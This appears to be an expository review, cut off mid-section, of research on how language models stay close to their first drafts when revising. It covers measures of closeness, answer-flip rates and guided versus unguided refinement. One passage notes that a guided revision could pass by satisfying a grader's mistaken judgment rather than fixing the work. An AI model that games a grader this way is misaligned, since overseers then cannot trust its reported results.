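# Anchoring on the first draft when language models revise their own output

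## How a model revises a draft, and how closeness to it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude, and the coding assistants that write and repair software all run on such models. People usually ask these systems to improve on their first output, sometimes with detailed comments and sometimes with little more than "improve this", and many automated systems make the same request. The revision is often the old text with a few words changed, or a derivation that looks new but ends at the same answer.

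Anchoring on the first draft explains only part of the similarity between a draft and its revision. The model might have written much the same text again anyway, or the user may have wanted most of it left alone. A revision counts as anchored when it is closer to the draft than an independent second attempt at the task would be, and the extra similarity goes beyond what the user asked to keep.

The draft is the model's first output for a task. A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with the draft or how to improve it, and can come from the model or another source. A revision is a new output that the model writes with the draft, and usually a critique, in its context. The context is the text the model receives before it starts to write.

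### The loop of draft, critique and revision

The common form of the loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, who used a single model, with no extra training, as writer, critic and reviser. Call the model M and the task x, and let ‖ stand for joining pieces of text end to end. The model writes a draft y₀ from an instruction and the task:

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

The same model then gets a different instruction, along with the task and the draft, and writes feedback:

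fb₀ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y₀)

A third instruction asks for an improved version in the light of that feedback:

y₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀)

In one example from Madaan and colleagues, the task is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. The draft uses a loop. The feedback says that this is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revision is a one-line function that uses it. The feedback instruction contains worked examples, which push the model towards comments that name a particular passage and a particular fix. The process then repeats with the revision, y₁, as the new draft, either for a set number of rounds or until the feedback contains a signal to stop. The experiments used GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and allowed at most four rounds, with most of the gain coming early. In the failures that Madaan and colleagues read by hand, the feedback was at fault far more often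 than the rewriting.

In practice they also kept the whole history in the prompt, so the revision step in round t was really this:

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

Earlier drafts were kept in the context so that the model could learn from past mistakes. But by the third revision, the context holds three earlier versions of what may be nearly the same text.

The letter M hides the step that matters most for anchoring. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything that precedes it, and picks one. If c is the full context (instruction, task, draft and critique), the probability of a revision y′ is a product:

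P(y′ | c) = P(y′₁ | c) · P(y′₂ | c, y′₁) · P(y′₃ | c, y′₁, y′₂) · …

So the model revises by writing the whole text again from the first token, rather than editing the draft in place as a person would in a word processor. Any sentence that survives is one the model has generated twice. The draft also influences every token of the new version, because it stays in the context c throughout. This doesn't establish whether the draft pulls the new version closer or pushes it away, since the model could just as well use the draft as a record of what to avoid.

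### Where the critique comes from

The model itself produces everything in the Self-Refine loop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, named this setting intrinsic self-correction, in which the model tries to fix its answer without outside information about whether it is right. Later work has kept the term, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) applies it strictly, allowing no tools, answer labels or human feedback. In guided revision, the model receives outside feedback about what is wrong. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, lists the usual sources of this feedback, including programs that run the code, search engines, reference answers, people and stronger models.

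A model can receive outside information about its draft even when no one writes a critique. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier successes depended on experimenters using the correct answer to decide when to stop the loop. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with this help, but fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction without it. These are 2023 models, but the same problem applies to experiments on newer ones, because asking a model to try again only when its draft is wrong reveals the error.

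More recent experiments vary how much information the feedback contains. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a bare verdict of failure, the raw test output, or a critique by a language model that might or might not know the grading criteria. The bare verdict falls between the two settings because it is outside information but doesn't say what is wrong. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave complete feedback. They used tasks that a program can check fully, such as writing a text of an exact length that contains certain phrases, and the program reported every remaining violation after each attempt. Since this feedback is always correct, the remaining failures are due to the reviser.

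Failure to revise is stronger evidence of anchoring when the model has received a sound critique than when it revises on its own. In intrinsic self-correction, the model may be right to leave its answer alone, because the draft may be correct. That explanation is ruled out when a sound critique names a fault and the revision still contains it. Results also differ between the two settings. In *RefineBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 problems, most models gained little from five turns of refining on their own and a good deal from guided refinement.

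### Three measures of closeness

The simplest measure is the unchanged rate, the share of revisions that keep the draft. For problems with a short final answer, researchers usually compare only the answers, so a revision counts as unchanged even if the model completely rewrote its reasoning but reached the same answer. For whole texts, the comparison can be very strict. Jiang and colleagues counted an output as a repeat only if it matched an earlier draft byte for byte, so one added comma would make it count as changed.

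The edit distance ratio fills in the ground between "identical" and "different". Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used it to compare the first and second answers of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and the ratio divides it by the total length of both. Suppose a draft has 100 tokens, the revision has 110, and 21 edits separate them:

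21 / (100 + 110) = 0.10

Those 21 edits could be ten inserted tokens and eleven replaced ones, which leaves 89 of the draft's 100 tokens unchanged. If a substitution counts as one edit, replacing all 100 tokens and adding ten more takes 110 edits, which gives a ratio of only 0.52. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means the revision is close to a new text, although it could be misread as meaning that half the draft changed.

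A high ratio also doesn't mean that the revision changed what needed changing. Yen and colleagues describe a task in which the model plays a strength coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused, as it should have, but the grading criteria required the refusal to explicitly cite the user's gender as the reason, and the feedback asked for that. All four revisions reworded the refusal but still cited the netball team. Edit distance would count the rewording as change, even though none of the revisions made the correction the feedback asked for.

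Where answers are simply right or wrong, a four-way table records what revision did to them. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives these counts for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, under intrinsic self-correction:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 186 | 44 |
| Wrong before | 381 | 708 |

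Accuracy rises from 17.4% (230 problems) to 43.0% (567 problems). Zhang derives two rates from the table. The harm rate is the share of right drafts that revision spoils, here 44 of 230, or 19.1%. The recovery rate is the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, here 381 of 1,089, or 35.0%. (*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) has the same pair under other names: its Confidence Level is one minus the harm rate, and its Critique Score is the recovery rate.) The change in accuracy follows from them:

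change = (share wrong before × recovery rate) − (share right before × harm rate)

For Llama-3.1-8B that is 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, a gain of about 25.5 points. A model with the same two rates that starts out 90% right would lose almost 14 points. Revision can hurt a model with good first drafts much more than it helps, so reluctance to change an answer can be sensible.

Papers use different denominators when they report how often revision turns a right answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues divide by all problems, and report a rate of 15.8% on a mathematics test for Gemini 1.5 Flash before self-correction training. Only 52.6% of the model's drafts were right, so Zhang's harm rate, which divides by the number of right drafts, would be 30%.

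The unchanged rate cannbe calculated from the table, because the 708 problems that were wrong both times include both answers that stayed the same and answers that changed from one error to another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate could be anywhere from 14% to 68%. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by counting "no change" separately from a wrong answer changed to another wrong one. The problem nearly disappears with yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. Based on Zhang's counts for Olmo-3.1-32B on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, the unchanged rate is about 96%, excluding outputs with no readable answer.

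Sometimes an answer stays the same or changes for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K problems right both before and after revision, with no flips in either direction. The procedure asked the model for a verdict of KEEP or CHANGE but defaulted to KEEP in 432 cases, so a software rule kept the answer for about a third of the problems. Revision can also appear to correct an answer when it has only fixed the format. As *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out, a program has to extract the final answer from free text, and its success rate can shift between draft and revision because, for example, the model ran out of its token budget.

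### Why an unchanged answer is not yet an anchored one

Suppose a model keeps its answer in 85% of revisions. Re-solving, in which the model answers the same questions again in a fresh conversation without the draft, gives a baseline for comparison. If the new answers match the old ones 70% of the time, seeing the draft accounts for only 15 of the 85 percentage points. Those 15 points still matter, because seeing the draft halves the share of answers that change, from 30% to 15%.

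A model can have a baseline of 70% without being especially confident. If it gives one answer 82% of the time and another 18% of the time, it will agree with itself in about 70% of pairs (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). Real models can be more repetitive. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled independent solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and grouped them by similarity of meaning. On average, two samples fell into about 1.2 groups, and 32 samples fell into only about 2.5. No sample had access to any other, so anchoring cannot explain the agreement.

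Yen and colleagues write an independent attempt as a draw from π(· | x), where x is the task, and a revision as a draw from π(· | x, H), where H contains the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Anchoring is how much closer a revision is to the draft than an independent attempt is.

The baseline depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so an independent attempt reproduces the draft almost exactly, and no revision can be closer. Kumar and colleagues ran their main evaluations at temperature zero, as did Huang and colleagues for two of their four models. Neither set of unchanged answers can be compared with a meaningful baseline unless someone samples new answers at a higher temperature.

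Besides the draft, the revision prompt typically includes an instruction such as "there might be an error in the solution above", which encourages change and, if strong enough, could bring the unchanged rate below the baseline. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated the draft's influence from the instruction's in experiments where one model revises another's work. In addition to plain re-solving, they ran a condition with the same review prompt and an empty placeholder where the draft would be. The difference between that condition and ordinary revision is due to the draft's content alone. They measured accuracy rather than closeness, but the same control would work for both.

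For long texts, the definition also has to cover what the critique asks to keep. Two independent essays on one subject will share few long runs of words, so almost any revision is closer to its draft than a second attempt would be. That is usually what the user wants. Someone who asks for a clearer second paragraph expects the other paragraphs back unchanged. Changing too much is also a fault. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given personal narratives and a general request to improve them. They significantly shifted all 13 of the stylistic markers studied, towards prose with fewer contractions and less of the first person. Yen and colleagues also saw revisions that dealt with every point in the feedback but still failed, because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. Closeness is a fault only where the critique calls for a substantive change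 and the revision does not make it.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the word "anchoring" in 1974 to describe how people start an estimate from a number at hand and adjust too little away from it. In their best-known experiment, people's guesses about African membership of the United Nations leaned towards a number from a rigged wheel of fortune. Applied to language models, the word describes a pattern in the outputs without identifying its cause. Ning and colleagues go further and use it for a suspected mechanism by which a model revising weak code gets stuck on it, but that mechanism still needs to be shown.

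There are four possible explanations for why a model's revision stays close to its first draft. The model may check the draft, find no fault and so have no reason to change it. The draft's text may make its own wording the most likely continuation, regardless of who wrote it. The model may favour the answer because it is the model's own, a tendency known as self-preference. Or training may have rewarded small edits, so that the model learned to make only those.

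## How often the second answer repeats the first

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that after two rounds of intrinsic self-correction, GPT-3.5's final answer matched its first on 74.7% of 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each round, they told the model to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then asked it to improve the answer based on the problems it had found.

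Among the other 25.3%, slightly more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and accuracy fell 1.2 points, from 75.9% to 74.7%. The share of answers kept was also 74.7%, which looks like a coincidence. Right-to-wrong changes affected at most about 13% of the problems, and wrong-to-right changes at most about 12%. In one problem that went from right to wrong, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is what he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When told to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in its calculation and ended up with a wrong answer.

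The 74.7% figure has no baseline showing how often the model would repeat its answer if it solved the problem again from scratch. Fresh attempts would also have varied at temperature 1, the setting used for GPT-3.5. In a separate experiment with a slightly older version of the model, Huang and colleagues took a majority vote over nine independent answers, and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 88.2%. Voting can help that much only if individual answers disagree fairly often.

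The other models in the study answered 200 randomly chosen questions per test. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo kept more of their answers than GPT-3.5 did. Llama-2-70B often abandoned correct answers, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. GPT-3.5 changed its answers much more often on CommonSenseQA than on GSM8K. Its CommonSenseQA accuracy fell by 37.7 points in the first round, so at least 37.7% of its answers changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

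### Rates on a yes-or-no test

Differences between models are clearest on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) put these questions to seven models and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." (A different Zhang wrote *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*) They reported each model's accuracy before and after the follow-up, and the share of its right answers that it changed.

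Those numbers are enough to calculate the unchanged rate on a yes-or-no test if every output contains a readable answer. Llama-3.1-8B first answered 69.6% of questions correctly, then changed 58.8% of those answers, or 40.9% of all answers. It finished with 49.2% correct, so it must have corrected wrong answers on another 20.5% of questions. In total, it changed 61.4% of its answers and left 38.6% unchanged. The first seven rows below come from the same calculation for each model that Zhang and colleagues tested. The last two come from the transition counts in Zhang's 2026 study of 29 open-weight models, which used more cautious follow-up prompts.

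| Model | Answers unchanged | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 58% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61% | 34% | 52% |
| Llama-2-7B | 76% | 27% | 20% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 16% | 37% |
| o1-preview | 83% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 11% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 5% | 35% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 96% | 1% | 21% |

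The two Llama 3 models at the top changed most of their right answers and most of their wrong ones. GPT-4o changed far fewer answers and was more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with over five times as many right answers as wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran all seven models at temperature zero, so these revisions differed from their drafts more than independent attempts would have, which is the opposite of anchoring. GPT-3.5-turbo also kept switching when asked repeatedly, changing its answer more than six times over ten rounds on 81.3% of the questions.

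### How the wording of the request matters

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on BoolQ fell 20.4 points after "Are you sure?". In Zhang's panel, the same model lost only one point on the same test, from 83.9% to 82.9%. The panel's default prompt asked for a quick double-check and added "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question." The first drafts also differed in accuracy, so the two experiments must have differed in more than the follow-up prompt. A small net loss can also occur when many answers change, if corrections nearly offset new errors.

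A controlled comparison in Zhang's study removes most of that doubt. It held the BoolQ drafts of 11 models fixed and varied only the instruction for revising them. The neutral instruction was to check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others more strongly favoured keeping the answer, and two favoured switching if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more strongly the instruction favoured switching, the more right answers the models abandoned, and the extra wrong answers they corrected didn't make up for the loss.

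Huang and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K. After one round, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when the prompt asked the model to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. On 200 questions, those are net losses of seven correct answers and one. With the milder second prompt, Llama-2 scored higher than with the first on GSM8K (58.0% rather than 43.5%) but lower on CommonSenseQA (24.0% rather than 37.5%).

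Asking a model "Are you sure?" may affect it much as telling it "You are wrong" does, even though the question sounds neutral. Zhang and colleagues used a trained probe to estimate, from the internal state of Llama-3-8B at each layer, how far the model leaned towards the right or the wrong answer. The resulting curves were nearly the same for both prompts.

They also removed parts of the conversation one at a time and measured how the probability of the model's final answer changed. The follow-up prompt was the most influential part more often when a model overturned a right answer than when it kept one. When a model kept a right answer, its first answer was never the most influential part. This suggests that the models answered the question again rather than copying their first answer, at least where the draft is only a yes or no, with little text to copy. Repeating the question after "Are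 you sure?" also reduced switching. GPT-4o overturned 6.0% of its right answers instead of 11.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B overturned 52.8% instead of 58.8%.

A little training had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four conversations, and the GPT models on ten, in which the model gave a right answer and then kept it. Afterwards the models overturned no right answers. But Llama-3.1-8B improved on its drafts by only 0.7 points. Since the test was yes-or-no, this means it changed about 0.7% of its answers, down from 61% before the training. The model seems to have learned to keep its answers, and there is little sign that it learned to judge whether they were right.

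### How the task matters

In Zhang's panel, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Results for individual models also varied widely between tests. Devstral-2-123B's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, so at least 60.9% of its answers there changed or became unreadable (unreadable answers counted as wrong). On GSM8K, it scored 39.2% before and after revision.

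This can't be attributed to the tasks alone, because the prompts also differed. The verifier prompt for arithmetic instructed the model to treat its previous answer as the default and keep it unless it could point to a concrete contradiction. In a separate tally of runs of this kind, Olmo-3.1-32B returned 1,225 KEEP verdicts and 26 CHANGE verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B returned 568 KEEP and 731 CHANGE, so it kept only about 44% of its answers despite the prompt.

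Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, but it started from an oddly low 17.4%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) reports an average of 86.5% before any correction for a group of models that includes this one. The most likely reason for the low starting score is that the drafts in Zhang's run had little room for reasoning; a documented run of another model in the same study stopped at 256 tokens. If so, the second pass was closer to a first proper attempt than to a correction, and Llama-3.1-8B's changed answers are weak evidence of how it revises a draft that it has reasoned through.

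On Corr2Cause, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept its first answer about 84% of the time and Phi-4-reasoning-plus about 88%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 84.77% before and after revision. This would happen if both models gave one fixed answer to every question, in which case they kept their answers for reasons unrelated to the drafts.

Some self-correction methods raise scores without outside help, so they must change many answers. Tie and colleagues tested several such methods on samples of about 100 questions per test. The Self-Refine loop raised the average score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%, so at least 22% of the answers must have changed. However, the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's usual four options, which suggests that the drafts had faults that had little to do with science. On GSM8K, Self-Refine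 added 5.3 points, while Reflexion, another method, lost 18.8 points when run without its usual tools.

Models failed to repeat a first success most often in AlfWorld, a text game in which the model carries out household tasks step by step. According to Zhang and colleagues, o1-mini failed on its second try in 92.3% of the 13 tasks it had first completed, and GPT-4o in 76.6% of its own. The model has to replay the whole game, so it can fail without having doubted its first solution. GPT-4o completed only 35% of the tasks on its first try, and if all the tasks were equally hard, a fresh attempt would fail on 65% of its earlier successes. GPT-4o lost 17.9% of its right answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 21.9% on a programming test.

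### Second thoughts inside one reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they reply. They often reach an answer partway through and then keep checking it. Nobody has asked for a revision, but the earlier answer is in the context, as a draft would be. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counted how often this checking changes the answer, using 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics tests.

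To find the answers inside a trace, they had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, list every line that stated an answer or was only a trivial step away from one (such as adding m and n when the problem asks for m + n). A separate program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong. Human checkers looked at 426 extracted candidates and accepted 94% of them.

Here, a reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. It is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or a wrong answer stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. The remaining reflections replace one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory and corrective ones usually made up less than 2%, a pattern that held for every model.

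These percentages overstate how strongly the models stick to their first answers. The extraction prompt called for a new entry every time the trace restated an answer, so a "confirmatory reflection" can contain no checking and end with a line that only puts the result in a box. Models also produced more candidate answers on easy problems, which adds many answers that needed no correction to the count. Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 candidates per trace on MATH500 and 3.9 on the much harder AIME 2024.

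Comparing only the first and last answer in each trace avoids both problems. Averaged over the five tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% on the first answer to 84.7% on the last, and DeepSeek-R1-0528's rose from 89.1% to 90.6%. Across the eight models, the net gain equaled 7% to 19% of the wrong first answers, which is still low but well above what "under 2%" suggests.

Kang and colleagues also tried to teach models to correct themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on traces from Qwen3-8B. The share of training problems whose trace included a correction ranged from none to all, but the chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed at about 4% to 6%.

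### Repeating the same kind of mistake

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether a second attempt fails in the same way as the first on a task with many possible answers. They asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

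The models included GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7. None of these experiments included commercial models released in 2026. Yen and colleagues tested newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but their counts of identical resubmissions come from runs with outside feedback.

Three judge models checked each puzzle for clarity, originality, difficulty, and a tempting wrong answer alongside a single right one. The model that wrote the puzzles then had to explain why the rejected ones had failed, write itself some advice, and try again. It had outside feedback on which puzzles had failed, so this isn't purely intrinsic self-correction. The share of valid puzzles rose from 23% to 44%. Of 567 failed retries, 85.4% failed in the same category as before.

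Most of that repetition would have happened by chance, because a few kinds of failure were so common. Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the failure categories among retries of the same type and got a repeat rate of 74.7%, about 11 percentage points below the observed rate. Even this difference may not be due to the first attempt, since the shuffle mixed the eight models together, and a model with one characteristic weakness would show it again in a fresh conversation. Only having the same model solve the problem again without seeing its first attempt could separate the effect of that attempt from the model's own weaknesses.

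The models' advice to themselves did little to prevent repeats. Retries without advice worked about as well as retries with keywords or step-by-step instructions, although retries with a written explanation of the failure did somewhat better. Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more from reflection than the others. In one case, o4-mini picked a well-known puzzle about lily pads spreading over a pond, reasoning that it was widely shared but not part of the test. The puzzle is actually a standard test item. On the retry, o4-mini submitted the same puzzle with the same justification.

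## The view that models see no reason to change the draft

A model may return its draft unchanged because it checked the draft and found nothing wrong. In that case the fault lies in the model's judgement, and there may be little anchoring left to explain. The argument runs in four steps:

1. A model gives a wrong answer because what it learned in training makes that answer look right.
2. When the same model checks the answer, it has only the same learning to go on.
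3. The wrong answer therefore tends to look right again, and the critique finds no fault or blames the wrong thing.
4. Having found no real fault, the model does best to keep the answer.

The first three steps are clearest for factual errors. A model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty will put that year in its draft, then check it against the same mistaken belief. The steps are weaker for occasional slips, because a model that usually gets a multiplication right could well catch a mistake on a second look.

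To illustrate the fourth step with numbers, suppose a model answers the same question many times, giving A 60% of the time, B 25% and C 15%, and suppose these shares match each answer's chance of being right. Its draft answer is A. Keeping A is right 60% of the time, and switching to B is right 25% of the time. Solving the problem again and using the new answer is right 44.5% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²), so without new information the model should always keep A.

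Two independent attempts would also agree only 44.5% of the time. The revisions of a model that sensibly kept A would match its drafts far more often than that, so the model would look anchored. A rate of unchanged answers above the re-solving baseline therefore doesn't refute this view. Drafts with answer B provide a better test, because a model that judges well should switch to A, while an anchored one would keep B.

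### What the models' own critiques contained

The oldest direct evidence comes from 2023, when the Self-Refine loop raised ChatGPT's score on school mathematics only from 74.8% to 75.0%. Madaan and colleagues found that in 94% of cases the feedback amounted to "everything looks good". About a quarter of the drafts were wrong, so ChatGPT must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong drafts, even if it approved every correct one. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain grew to five points or more.

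Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions by hand, taken from mathematics and a task of making programs faster. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed the wrong fix, and in only 6% (about two cases) did the model misapply good feedback. Most of these failures don't fit the view that models see no reason to change the draft, since a critique that proposes a fix, even a wrong one, has found something to change. But the failures did come mostly from the critique rather than the rewriting.

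One program in the study used six nested loops to find the cheapest way to make up an amount. The model's first attempt to speed it up only changed how the program read its input. After writing feedback that identified the nested loops as the problem, the model completely rewrote the program with a much faster method, even though the old version was still in its context.

Vicuna-13B, a small model of the time, is a counterexample. Even when Madaan and colleagues gave it the correct feedback, it often repeated its output or generated an invented conversation. They suspected that its training on conversations had left it poor at following this kind of prompt.

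### Choosing among one's own answers

A request for a critique might be a bad way to get at what a model can judge. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested the judgement without asking for any critique. (This is a different Jiang from the first author of *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*.) They sampled several answers to each question from a model, then showed the model its own answers as a numbered list and asked it to pick the best. The test compares two scores:

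difference = score of the answer the model picks − score of an answer picked at random

If checking were easier than solving, the difference should be clearly positive. The experiments covered 14 models from 2023 and 2024, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4-Turbo, on mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. Picking had a statistically significant advantage in only two comparisons, both on general knowledge and both small. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, rose from 67.1% to 69.2%. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3%, while the chat version of Llama-2-70B fell from 42.5% to 36.6%, which is worse than picking at random would have done.

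This test is weaker evidence against the stronger models than it appears. The model's choice makes no difference when all the sampled answers agree, and a model that is right 93.6% of the time leaves few questions on which choosing could help. The strongest models had small positive differences on nearly every task, and a lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that there is no difference.

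In a follow-up experiment that bears more directly on the argument, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with ones that were easier to rule out. For general knowledge they used a correct answer to some other question, and for mathematics they multiplied or divided the model's wrong number by 100. The models now picked the right answer far more often than chance on general knowledge, and every model improved on mathematics. So the models could follow the instructions and pick out an answer. They had trouble telling their own mistakes from the truth, as one would expect from the first three steps, although almost any judge would do better with such easy alternatives.

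They also reran several Self-Refine tasks and asked the models to choose between the earlier output and the refined one. The models preferred the refined one 46.5% to 58.7% of the time, depending on the task. In one task, writing a sentence using a long list of given words, refinement often just made the previous sentence longer. The score kept rising from round to round, even when the longer sentences did not address the feedback and added no new words from the list.

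The argument should fail for problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* lists several. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Finding a combination can be hard, but checking one takes a single calculation. When an answer lists politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately. The survey, which covers work up to May 2024, found successful self-correction in cases like these, but no convincing example for general tasks when the only feedback came from a prompted model.

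In some apparent successes, the revision step included information that the drafting step lacked. Experiments on removing harmful content, for instance, often left the instruction to write harmless text until the revision step. In Self-Refine, some of the worked examples in the drafting prompt didn't match the task, while those in the revision prompt did. The drafts changed because of this new information about what was wanted. The survey concludes that models can refine their output when the feedback is reliable, and that producing such feedback is the bottleneck.

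### What happens when someone names the fault

*RefineBench* (ICLR 2026) tests that conclusion on newer models by having each one revise the same drafts with and without guidance. Nearly half of its 1,000 problems are in mathematics and statistics, and many of the rest are essay questions from South Korean universities or the California Bar Exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. For example, one essay task is to explain hate crimes against Asian Americans, with several passages supplied, and one of its checklist questions is whether the response identified the central phenomenon in the first passage.

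Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then revised them by hand. Experts with doctorates judged 96.1% of 854 sampled items appropriate. GPT-4.1 rates whether a response meets each item, and its ratings matched human ratings 90% of the time.

A run has five turns, of which the first produces the draft. Without guidance, the model decides at each later turn whether to stop or to keep refining. With guidance, it receives the checklist items that its last response failed. A response passes only if it meets every item. These are the pass rates, in percent, for seven of the 34 models:

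| Model | Draft | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points or lost more than 2.5. With guidance, most of the commercial reasoning models scored above 90%. The large open-weight models did less well than the paper's abstract suggests, with only DeepSeek-R1 above 90%. Llama-3.1-8B still failed on about 70% of the problems after four rounds of feedback on what was missing, so the missing error signal is only part of the problem for a small model. The same grader supplied the feedback and marked the result, so a guided revision could pass by satisfying a mistaken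 judgment by the grader.

On average, the unguided models stopped refining around the third or fourth turn, although fewer than a third of their responses passed. DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn, and 96% of its checklist results stayed the same in the first revision. By the third turn of a probability problem, it reasoned that the solution was complete and "no substantive refinements are needed". A model that saw nothing to fix would behave this way. But its checks would also be short if the draft discouraged it from working through the problem again, so the token counts fit either explanation.

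Two further experiments varied how much information the model received. In the first, *RefineBench* showed models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate reached 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist, and Llama-3.1-70B's reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6%. Most of the gain came in the first revision. The models evidently could find and fix many of their own faults once they had the checklist.

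That result also narrows the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only the same training to draw on when it checked its drafts, yet a list of criteria was enough to make its checks useful. Much of what it had lacked was the grader's standard, which it could hardly have guessed in full. Since language models derived most of the checklists from reference answers, some items may also have given away part of a solution. Both conditions started from drafts written without the checklist, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fresh answer written with the checklist would have done better.

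In the second experiment, models received feedback on only half of the checklist items. They addressed those items accurately but struggled with the others. The same model was revising the same draft, so the contrast can't come from a general inability to rewrite. Anchoring could still explain it, though. If models tend to keep a draft's wording unless feedback addresses it, they would change the parts the feedback covered and leave the rest.

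When models revised without guidance, the share of individual checklist items that their responses met often fell, although the pass rates could give the impression that the drafts were left alone. Over five turns, the share fell from 47.3% to 37.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 44.8% to 34.5% for DeepSeek-R1. These models were making their responses worse, which is a different failure from leaving the draft unchanged.

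Unguided refinement did help in some cases. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on the law questions. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points across *RefineBench* but 13.4 on AIME 2024, equivalent to about four of its 30 problems.

### When the draft is someone else's

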